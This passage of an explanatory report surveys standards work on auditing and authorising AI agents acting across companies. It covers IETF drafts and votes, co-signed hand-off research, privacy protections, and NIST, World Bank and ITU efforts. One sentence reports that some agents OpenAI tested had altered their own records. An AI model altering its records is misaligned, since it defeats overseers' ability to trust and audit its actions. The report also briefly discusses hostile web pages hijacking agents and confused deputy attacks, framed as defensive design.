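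B's backdated record would have a receipt from Friday. That would look suspicious because Kühlewind and Birkholz want companies to register important records before the records leave their systems, or as soon as the network allows. But a receipt doesn't show that a record is true, and B could register a false one promptly on Tuesday. A dishonest log operator could also show Acme and C different versions of the log, so Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering with several logs where that risk matters.

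Small companies may find an outside log too much trouble for a $400 delivery. The September revision added a simpler option, in which each agent keeps its own records and sends them to the other over their existing connection. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that this requires more trust in the agents' operators. If the records are signed, however, B and C would at least each hold copies that the other couldn't replace without detection.

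### Evidence about the environment

A record can also include attestation, which is evidence about the system that produced the record. The weakest form is the agent's own signed statement. The stronger form uses RATS, the IETF's framework for remote attestation. A machine reports its running software and configuration, and a separate verifier compares the report with reference values and issues a result.

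Of these proposals, this one comes closest to letting an outsider check isolation itself. If Acme's platform enforces a $5,000 cap and the evidence covers that setting, B could learn that the cap existed without taking the platform's word for it. B would still need somebody to explain what a correct configuration looks like, and it wouldn't know whether Dana or anyone else at Acme had chosen the figure. Attestation is optional in the draft, and Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest recording its absence because auditors may care about it.

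### The proposed AUDIT group

Kühlewind and Birkholz want an IETF working group to turn the architecture into standards. They published its first version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, in May 2026. On May 22, Kühlewind requested a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to test interest in a topic before creating a group. Pam Dingle of Microsoft supported the request. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) argues that when an action spans several companies, existing logs and authorization systems can't show who started it, under what authority, and how the permissions changed along the way.

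The group would define the architecture, record formats, and additions to protocols such as HTTP and OAuth, and would give advice on running the system. It would leave audit policies and compliance rules to others.

In the IETF mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, Birkholz (2026) passed on a warning from Thomas Fossati that the plan overlapped with at least four existing groups, which Fossati thought was "both good and bad". In the same thread, Brooks (2026) asked how users, agents and services would prove their identities. Kühlewind replied that AUDIT would not define new ways to do this and would rely on other groups' work. Even with a finished AUDIT standard, B would therefore have to find out elsewhere whether a key belonged to the real Acme.

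Kieran Sweeney, who is building a delegation product for consumer agents, pointed out that many shops don't use OAuth and recognise a customer only by a session cookie. He asked for a receipt format that would work on those sites too. Kühlewind answered that linking different kinds of delegation chain was out of scope, but that the audit architecture should also work with other authorization methods. Sweeney has a commercial interest in the issue, but his point fits Meta's Muse, which entered Amazon through the customer's ordinary login.

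The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on July 6. The request's history gives no reason. The overlap may have counted against it, but that is only a guess.

AUDIT got a session in San Francisco in November. The IETF set aside about 90 minutes, including half an hour for open discussion of what the group should cover, and ruled out presentations of particular technical solutions. Speakers were to describe how auditing would help ordinary users, companies that set up cloud services, and people who need a record of audio and text conversations. Such a session can't create a working group, and it is unclear whether the IETF will form one.

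### Hand-offs signed by both companies

The four kinds of record can't settle the Acme dispute if B says it never gave C the job and C says it did, because each has a record signed only by itself. Lifei Liu and Haoran Yu, two independent researchers, studied this problem in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (August 2026). They wanted an auditor to be able to establish which company released a particular message and whether both companies had agreed to a hand-off.

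Output evidence covers the message an agent sends and is separate from other evidence. When organisation C's agent writes "Express van booked, $650", the software that C uses to run the agent computes a hash of the exact text and signs it, together with the time, an expiry date and a one-time number. The agent never holds the signing key. C can't later claim that the message said $400, and if organisation B alters the message, it will no longer match the signed hash. The signature doesn't show that the message was sensible.

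Ancestry evidence covers the hand-off. Liu and Yu compared three ways to connect C's record to B's:

- In a **signed linked list**, C's record includes a hash of B's record, and C signs it.
- In a **Merkle chain**, C's record includes a single hash that covers all the earlier records, and C signs it. This could let an auditor check one earlier record without seeing the rest, although Liu and Yu didn't test that use.
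- In a **co-signed graph**, B and C both sign the same text, which contains a hash of B's record and nearly everything in C's.

As long as every key stays secret, an auditor using any of the three designs can detect that somebody has removed a record from the middle of a chain, moved it between chains or changed it after later records referred to it. But in the first two designs, a thief who has C's key can take the hash of any record of B's that the thief can see, write a new record saying that B ordered a $650 delivery, and sign it as C. Every check passes because neither design requires B's signature. In the co-signed design, the auditor looks for B's signature on this exact hand-off and doesn't find one. The thief can't reuse an old signature of B's, because it covers different text.

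Liu and Yu model this as a game in which the attacker holds one company's key and tries to get a hand-off accepted as coming from a company that never approved it. In the first two designs, the attacker always wins if the stolen key belongs to the company receiving the job. In the co-signed design, the attacker's chance of winning is negligible unless they can forge a signature or find two texts with the same hash.

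| Stolen key | What the thief attempts | Linked list or Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's | Claim that B gave C a job | Succeeds | Fails |
| B's | Change B's record after C's record refers to it | Fails | Fails |
| One company's | Rewrite the later records within that company | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| B's and C's | Invent a hand-off between them | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Requiring two signatures is somewhat less convenient, because B's signing system has to be online when C needs the signature, and the hand-off fails if B refuses or doesn't answer. In Liu and Yu's live test, the company assigning the work signed only after the other company's model had written its answer. The signature is therefore evidence of a hand-off and doesn't replace permission given in advance.

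### What the tests measured

Liu and Yu first tested their own verification software on altered chains, making 1,000 for each of five kinds of tampering in each design. They then repeated four of the kinds with the full set of checks on every record. The software rejected all 27,000 chains. They acknowledge that the result shows that the software follows its rules but is not a test of the cryptography. They also chose the attacks themselves. The fifth kind, in which one agent hands out more jobs than it is allowed to, is detectable only if the verifier keeps count.

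For the live test, three programs on one laptop stood in for separate companies. One agent found a second through the A2A protocol, which called a tool through MCP, and a small language model wrote the answer. Liu and Yu ran 30 tasks with each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Average time per task | Size of evidence | Forged hand-off made with the stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 770.8 ms | 0 bytes | Nothing to check |
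| Signed linked list | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes | Accepted |
| Co-signed graph | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes | Rejected |

The co-signed design was faster than the linked list even though it does more work, so differences of this size are probably mostly chance. The model spent about 680 of the 813 milliseconds writing the answer. In a separate test on three Amazon servers in different data-centre zones, all 1,000 valid chains passed, and it took an average of 3.7 milliseconds to create the evidence and 5.0 to check it. These times exclude encrypted connections and the key-storage services that companies normally use.

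Overhead is therefore no more of an obstacle here than it was for AIP, and the design's assumptions matter more. The verifier has a list of approved companies and their keys, so someone must first add any unknown carrier to it. The design also assumes that the software running each agent signs what the agent actually released. In Liu and Yu's tests, the same two researchers ran all three "companies" on one machine, so the tests reveal little about how real companies would agree on a list of keys.

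An auditor who had both kinds of record could answer the six questions as follows:

| Question | Linked audit records | Co-signed hand-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the agent? | The agent named in each record, on the word of whoever signed it | The company whose approved key signed |
| For whom does it act? | Dana, with a link to her instruction | The company at the start of the chain |
| What permission did it receive, and may it pass it on? | The limits in each delegation record | Both companies agreed to the hand-off, but its limits are in a separate field that the tests didn't cover |
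| Does this exact request fall within it? | The auditor compares the records | Not covered |
| Is the permission still in force? | The transition records show what was in force at the time | The expiry date and any withdrawn key |
| Could a third party establish this later? | Yes, if the companies recorded events honestly and registered them in time | Yes, for each message and hand-off, if no more than one of the two keys was stolen |

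### What linked records reveal about people

The shared identifier that lets an auditor trace a delivery also lets others trace a person. Heather Flanagan, who writes about digital identity, raised this objection after attending the IETF's November meeting, in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026). Flanagan first asks why anyone wants to identify an agent. A service may want to know who is liable, offer the agent a better way to use the site, keep out attackers or protect advertising income. Each purpose requires different information, and some may not require the agent's identity.

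A service can also check whether an agent has permission without learning who gave it. For example, Carrier C needs to know that somebody entitled to spend Acme's money approved a delivery of up to $400, but it doesn't need Dana's name.

Flanagan is most concerned about what records of intent would disclose. Ordinary web tracking might show that someone visited several airline websites, while an agent's instructions might show that they wanted a flight suited to a medical condition, below a certain price, and in time for a job interview their employer didn't know about. If several services used the same identifier, they could connect that flight with the person's search for housing or medical care. She compares this with cross-site tracking, which engineers have spent years trying to limit.

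Her flight is much like the one in Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft. The traveller who received the wrong ticket needs a record of the original instruction to prove the mistake, and that instruction may mention the medical condition and the interview.

Kühlewind and Birkholz accept much of the objection. They write that the identifier for a job reveals that the job exists and roughly how large it is, and that the list of actors reveals who took part earlier. They suggest several protections:

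- **Hashes in place of contents.** A company registers only a hash of the conversation and keeps the text itself. Somebody could still guess a short text such as "deliver for $400" and check whether the hash matches, so the company should add a random value, called a salt, before hashing. The entry would still reveal that something happened at a certain time.
- **Different identifiers for different services.** B and C would then be unable to match their records by comparing numbers. Where an auditor needs the link, the agent can encrypt a common identifier so that only that auditor can read it.
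- **A substitute at the company's border.** Acme replaces the list of actors with a meaningless number before the request leaves, and only Acme's records show whom it stands for.

Acme is a party to the delivery dispute, so it could refuse to say what the substitute number means. To prevent this, Acme could encrypt the list that explains the number on Tuesday, before anybody has a reason to hide it. C would hold the encrypted copy, which only an agreed auditor could decrypt, and the auditor would do so only if the companies disagreed.

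Selective disclosure goes further by letting an agent reveal some parts of a signed grant while hiding others. The usual method computes a separate hash for each field:

```
digest = hash(salt + field name + value)
```

Suppose Acme's grant has fields for the buyer, the purpose, the limit and the expiry date. Acme signs the list of four digests. The agent sends C that signed list, plus the salts and values for the limit and the expiry date. C recomputes those two digests, finds them in the list and checks Acme's signature. C learns that Acme approved up to $400 until Friday, but not the buyer or the purpose. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent takes a similar approach. The signed list is the same wherever the agent shows it, so two services that compared records could tell that they had dealt with the same grant. Issuing a fresh grant for each service avoids this but makes more work for Acme.

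Sharing records of the bearings order carries a modest privacy risk. A competitor might learn from C's records how much Acme buys, and Dana's name on a purchase order reveals little about her. Flanagan's traveller faces a much greater risk. A signed grant for "economy, cancellable, under $300" would be enough to show that the airline's agent had sold the wrong ticket. The traveller could keep the reasons for the trip in a private record, with a hash made on the day of the request so that any later change could be detected. They would need to disclose that record only to show that their own agent had misunderstood them.

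## Which standards bodies are working on it and how far they are

Acme, B and C could agree on their own format for signed grants, but B has two hundred other customers, and a carrier won't write new software for every supplier's format. Both need a format that many companies already support, which usually means a published standard.

Many organisations are writing standards for AI, though often for different problems. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) found less direct duplication between the IETF and the W3C, which develops web standards, than people might expect. The IETF's AI Preferences group, for example, is working on a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may train on their content, which is a separate question from whether Acme's agent may order bearings.

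### How to read an IETF draft

People often describe a document as "an IETF draft" when nobody but its author has agreed to it. A draft normally goes through these stages:

1. Anybody submits an Internet-Draft, which expires after about six months unless the author renews it.
2. A working group adopts the draft. From then on the group decides what goes into it.
3. The group holds a last call for objections.
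4. An area director, who oversees several groups, reviews the text, and the IETF's steering group approves it.
5. The IETF publishes it as a numbered RFC. Some RFCs are standards, and others only give information or advice.

The file name usually shows whether a group has adopted a draft. The agent authentication draft by Kasselman and colleagues began as `draft-klrc-aiagent-auth` and became `draft-ietf-wimse-aims` on adoption. But in July, the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* listed 12 related documents for a proposed working group. At least two had "agentproto" in their file names, although no such group existed to adopt them.

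| Stage | Documents described in earlier sections | What B can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Published standard | OAuth token exchange, Rich Authorization Requests, HTTP Message Signatures | A stable text |
| Adopted by a working group | AIMS, identity chaining, Cross App Access, transaction tokens | A group has taken on the problem, but details may change |
| Individual draft | Prakash's AIP, Beyer's problem statement, Kühlewind and Birkholz's audit architecture | The authors' own proposal |

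### Identity for running programs

The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) group adopted AIMS. The group develops ways for workloads, or running programs, to prove their identity to one another.

WIMSE first discussed AIMS at length at an online meeting in June (IETF, 2026). Yaron Sheffer, who is helping to finish several of the group's documents, gave it "a definite yes" but said it read like a shopping list of standards. He wanted a clearer account of how the WIMSE and OAuth parts fit together, especially for authorization. The group was also reminded that it had to finish its existing documents before the IETF's leadership would let it take on more.

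Yaroslav Rosomakho presented the draft in Vienna in July. According to the IETF's notes, four people supported it, two of whom appear to be among the draft's authors. One participant opposed adopting it for now, saying it confused definitions. The chair promised a call for adoption, and WIMSE had adopted the draft by September 9.

Although the group has adopted AIMS, the July text by Kasselman and colleagues lists its intended status as "Informational". Unless the group changes this, the finished RFC would give advice on using other standards rather than be a standard itself. Some of those other standards are also unfinished. In July, WIMSE's format for program credentials was in last call, and its authors hoped to finish before the November meeting in San Francisco. WIMSE's document on proof of possession had made little progress since the group's previous meeting.

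WIMSE's architecture also leaves out how one company finds the keys for another company's trust domain. Rosomakho and Arndt Schwenkschuster have proposed in an individual draft that each domain publish a file describing itself, much as OAuth servers already do. B could then fetch Acme's keys automatically. At the July meeting, one participant asked what such a relationship would mean for authorization between companies.

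Another WIMSE document specifies how programs sign web requests. The signature includes the intended recipient, so it stays valid when a proxy rewrites the address, and it can tie each response to its request. Sheffer told the meeting that this work is not aligned with Web Bot Auth, the IETF's other project for signing such requests. There may be good reasons for that, because the WIMSE method is mainly for a company's own programs and Web Bot Auth is mainly for visitors to public websites. But B sells to companies through a website, so its programmers might have to support both.

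WIMSE heard several other individual proposals that day. Karthik Rampalli's draft, PEDIGREE, addresses the case where a main agent starts sub-agents and lets them use its credentials, so the receiving service treats every request as coming from the main agent. Participants replied that proof of possession should already make such sharing difficult, and that OAuth has ways to prevent it. Their reply is convincing only for platforms that require proof of possession.

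### Permission between companies

The OAuth working group deals more directly with Acme's order. At the July meeting, Brian Campbell, who works on both OAuth and WIMSE documents, described OAuth as the method for use outside a trust domain and WIMSE as the method for use within it. By that division, Acme's dealings with B belong to the OAuth group, whose identity chaining specification is close to publication.

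The boundary between the WIMSE and OAuth groups is not always clear. Paul Carlton asked WIMSE for a way to let programs reach a user's data while the user is offline, without the long-lived refresh tokens that OAuth normally uses for this. Acme's agent has the same need when it orders on Tuesday with permission Dana gave on Monday. Participants told Carlton that the problem probably belonged to the OAuth group and suggested building on identity chaining. One thought that an older OAuth extension, user-managed access, might already cover it, because it lets people approve access in advance.

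Some participants also questioned whether permissions always narrow as a job passes between companies. George Fletcher told the WIMSE meeting that they don't always, and two days later Justin Richer, one of its chairs, made a similar point, describing narrowing as often an expansion of rights within a limited scope. In the Acme example, the authority to spend Acme's money has shrunk to $400 by the time it reaches B's agent, but that agent can look up C's discounted rates in B's own files, which Acme's agent could never open. A rule that compares each grant with the one before it, like AIP's, therefore has to compare only permissions that come from the same principal.

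In November, the OAuth and WIMSE working groups held a joint session on what an OAuth client ID identifies. Flanagan, who attended, reports that engineers have not always distinguished a piece of software from a running copy of it. Suppose Acme runs ten copies of its purchasing agent under one client ID and a hostile web page takes over one of them. A platform receiving their requests would have to block all ten or none, unless their tokens also identified the copy.

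### The July vote on agent communication

Agentproto is a proposal for a working group on how agents communicate. Krishnan requested a session on May 17 (*Agent Communication Protocols*, 2026), and the IETF approved the request on June 11. The IETF counted 368 people at the two-hour session in Vienna on July 23.

The proposers wanted a session layer, a shared way for protocols such as MCP and A2A to start, pause and stop conversations among agents. They also wanted a framework describing how the work of other IETF groups fits together. In one of their examples, a traveller who has booked a trip through several agents says, "cancel the hotel, keep the flight", and the message has to reach the right agents. Dana would need something similar to cancel the delivery but keep the bearings. However, stopping a task is easier than withdrawing permission, because it can rely on the agents' cooperation.

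The chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions, and the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) give these results:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
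| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

People in the room supported a group with this charter by three to one, but rejected the charter's scope by more than three to one. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the proposers, warned against treating a vote on whether the scope was correct as a vote on whether it was complete. The discussion suggests that people disliked the scope for different reasons. Some wanted to drop the framework, and Ted Hardie wanted to rewrite the whole charter around passing context between companies. Pamela Dingle suggested adding more on revocation and on work across domains.

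Most of the six questions would remain outside the group's work. Suresh Krishnan, who had requested the session, expected OAuth to handle what an agent may do. Stephen Farrell thought the authorization information that agents would have to pass along was very complicated, and that nobody had shown it could be handled safely. He suggested waiting until others had built something that worked.

Naveed Ihsanullah raised a gap that matters more to B and C than any dispute about sessions. The proposed charter cited auditing as a reason for the work, but an auditor who arrives months later needs to know who owned the agent after its sessions have ended and its credentials have expired. WIMSE and OAuth provide credentials for use while the agent is running. He asked whether the group would treat lasting ownership as a gap or assume that someone else was handling it. Thomas Hardjono asked a similar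 question about legal liability and mentioned that the American Bar Association was interested. The draft minutes, which a chair compiled with an AI tool and asked participants to correct, record no answer to either question.

The votes were not binding. The area director, Charles Eckel, promised a new mailing list, where the chairs were to reopen discussion of the charter and its scope. The IETF's leadership must still approve a charter before a working group can form. The IETF handles auditing separately, through the AUDIT proposal.

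### NIST's ten tenets

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. The initiative's identity work takes place at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which shows companies and federal agencies how to use existing security standards. The center's guidance is voluntary for private companies.

The center published a concept paper in February and asked for comments. It received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's report on a conference talk by Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity program. He said standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when the center starts such a project. NIST later published a summary of the responses. In August, it described problems already occurring, such as people giving their agents too many of their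 own credentials.

On October 27, Galluzzo and three colleagues set out ten principles for agent identity systems. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), each agent should have its own identity, separate from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should take part in riskier decisions. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and require a record that the agent can't alter without detection. Some of the agents that OpenAI tested in July had altered their records.

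NIST agrees with part of the argument about isolation. It writes in its post that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and treats several protections as necessary together. In a confused deputy attack, for example, somebody tricks a program into misusing its own permissions. To stop this, NIST wants proper delegation, narrow access, rules kept apart from the agent, and access decisions that don't depend on an AI model's judgement.

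The tenets touch on nearly all of the six questions, but B can't use them to check a token. NIST hasn't chosen a format for a $5,000 limit or said how B should establish that a key belongs to Acme. It acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. The center plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a detailed practice guide. A demonstration with two separate companies would be particularly useful.

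### Governments, the ITU and the World Bank

Governments face the problem of verifying an agent's authority whenever one applies for a benefit or renews a licence for somebody. Ukraine's Diia.AI already lets citizens request an income certificate by chat, and a service in Abu Dhabi renews trade licences before they expire.

At a webinar on November 11, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rated how well existing government systems could handle such requests. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports four ratings:

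- Confirming who approved an action, through a national ID system, is **strong**.
- Establishing for whom the agent acts is **partial**.
- Proving that a person may represent a company is **weak**, and often rests on administrative records alone.
- Confirming that an exact action falls within the agent's authority is still **"to be built"**.

In Acme's case, a government could be fairly sure of Dana's identity, but not that she could spend Acme's money or that her agent could place this order. AIP chains and purchase mandates don't establish Dana's own authority either, but they are better at showing which exact action was authorized. The World Bank's rating doesn't conflict with these limits because it covers what governments have in place.

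Eichholtzer suggested that a grant should record the principal, the person who gave the grant, the agent, the permitted acts and limits, the grant's current status, and whether the agent may pass it on. She also wanted it to state whether people must act jointly. Many companies require two signatures on large purchases, but AIP's template names only one principal.

A service could check such a grant in three ways. It could hold the authorization record itself, as a shop does in the Personal Agent Protocol. It could ask an authoritative source, as Finnish online services do through Suomi.fi, a state service that confirms in real time whether somebody may act for another person or organisation. Or it could accept signed evidence that the agent brings. Finland's approach works because one public body keeps a register that every service accepts. B has no such register for a customer abroad, which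 makes signed evidence more attractive.

The World Bank, which doesn't write technical standards, is working with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, which does. The ITU's new Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI scheduled its first in-person meeting for November 30 and December 1 at UNESCO in Paris. Taking part didn't require ITU membership, and the group was asking governments for examples of how they would use agents. Focus groups prepare material for the ITU's permanent study groups and can't approve standards themselves, so an ITU standard is probably some way off.

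China has its own national standard on agent interconnection. Chinese companies also take part in the IETF, where staff from China Mobile, Huawei and Alibaba presented much of the agentproto proposal.

### Foundations that maintain the building blocks

The OpenID Foundation can publish specifications for login and related functions. Its community group on AI identity produced South's paper, which describes the gaps but isn't a specification. Its Shared Signals working group is closer to practical use for agents, since it defines the cancellation notices AIMS relies on. Its AuthZEN group defines how a service queries a policy server about whether somebody may take a given action. Acme could use that for its own finance system, but B could check Acme's policy this way only if Acme accepted its queries.

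The W3C has published standards for decentralized identifiers and verifiable credentials, the formats that let a chamber of commerce vouch for Acme's key. It also has a community group on agent protocols, but such groups are open to anyone and their reports aren't W3C standards. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry association, develops specifications that build on the W3C formats and has a group on trusted agents.

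The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Developers already use MCP widely, so a change to it could reach B faster than a new standard. The work on delegation is at an early stage. MCP's *Agents Charter* describes how developers currently handle delegation to agents through improvised conventions, and assigns a working group to decide which gaps need a change to the protocol.

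### Adapting existing standards or writing new ones

According to Galluzzo, more respondents to NIST's concept paper wanted to develop existing standards than wanted something more radical.

Kasselman and colleagues belong to that camp, and Rosomakho's July presentation of AIMS listed inventing new protocols as something to avoid. Brian Trammell made a related point about agentproto, that agents are just programs communicating with each other. He considered the speed at which they form and change connections new, and thought it might justify a small set of additions.

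Others think existing protocols are not enough for agents. Yao and Liu (2026), in *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)*, argue that current agent protocols allow basic messaging and access to tools but lack the foundations for open use across the internet. Hood (2026), in *AGTP*, argues for a dedicated agent protocol rather than further changes to HTTP. Both are individual drafts. At the agentproto session, Suhas Nandakumar described dozens of agent frameworks that each send messages in their own way, so developers have to write custom connections between them. Connecting every pair of 12 frameworks this way would take 66 connections.

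Dick Hardt, who edited the main OAuth 2.0 standard, has proposed an alternative called AAuth, built around a "mission" that connects separate requests to one goal. Acme's mission would be to buy parts from B by Friday for up to $5,000, and it would include both the order and the delivery. Hardie cautioned that a token linking a request to a mission is different from a token that permits the request, and wanted to keep the two separate. The mission could still help an auditor connect B's records with C's.

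The Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, tried to extend its framework for identity risks to agents but decided they needed a separate one, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Its reasons were that agents have no fixed location, may exist for only seconds and are easy to copy. Kantara was comparing agents with people, but ordinary programs are also short-lived and easy to copy, and engineers designed SPIFFE and WIMSE for them. Kantara's stronger point is "identity drift", in which an agent gains new abilities while its permissions and level of trust stay the same. If Acme's platform switched the agent to a more capable model, the agent's credential might not change.

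Adapting workload standards also has limits. Dingle told the WIMSE meeting that she didn't think all agents were workloads. Perplexity's Comet, for example, runs on the user's own computer, where no company can vouch for it. AIMS suits Acme's cloud agent much better than it suits Comet.

The two camps are partly arguing about different things. Yao, Liu and Hood are mainly concerned with how agents communicate, but an agent could send an ordinary OAuth token over a new protocol, and B would have the same doubts about the token as before. The best argument for new work on authority is that OAuth gives C only B's word about what Acme allowed. A standard for grants that C can check would fill that gap, whether engineers add it to OAuth or base it on Biscuit.

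Adapting existing standards is the more practical option for now. At the agentproto session, 137 respondents said they would write or review drafts, but only 42 said they would implement the result. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the people behind MCP and A2A, which already handle sessions at scale, would rebuild those protocols on a new IETF layer. Commercial interests affect both camps. Several of the companies whose staff wrote AIMS sell products based on the standards it would extend, while companies with no established identity business have more to gain from a fresh start.

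The table shows how far each body has got and which of the six questions it addresses.

| Body | What it can decide | Stage reached | Questions it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF, WIMSE group | How programs identify themselves | Adopted AIMS by September 2026; its credential format was in last call in July | Who runs the agent |
| IETF, OAuth group | How services grant and exchange access | Token exchange published; identity chaining close to publication | For whom the agent acts, what permission it received, and partly whether that is still in force |
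| IETF, agentproto | Nothing until the IETF approves a charter | July vote for a group but against its scope | Possibly whether the user still wants the task done |
| NIST | US guidance, voluntary for companies | Ten tenets published; demonstrations and a practice guide planned | Nearly all six, as goals without a format |
| OpenID Foundation | Specifications for login, access decisions and cancellation notices | Working specifications, plus a paper on the gaps for agents | Whether the permission is still in force |
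| W3C and Decentralized Identity Foundation | Formats for identifiers and signed credentials | General formats published; groups on agents at work | Who signed a claim, if B trusts the issuer |
| Agentic AI Foundation | The Model Context Protocol | Protocol in wide use; delegation under review | Partly who runs the agent |
| FIDO Alliance | Standards for login and payment approval | Reviewing AP2 | What the buyer permitted, and whether a purchase fits |
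| ITU | International standards, through its study groups | Focus group collecting examples | For whom the agent acts and what it may do |
| World Bank | No standards; it advises governments | Ratings of existing systems, November 2026 | For whom the agent acts, and whether an action is within its authority |
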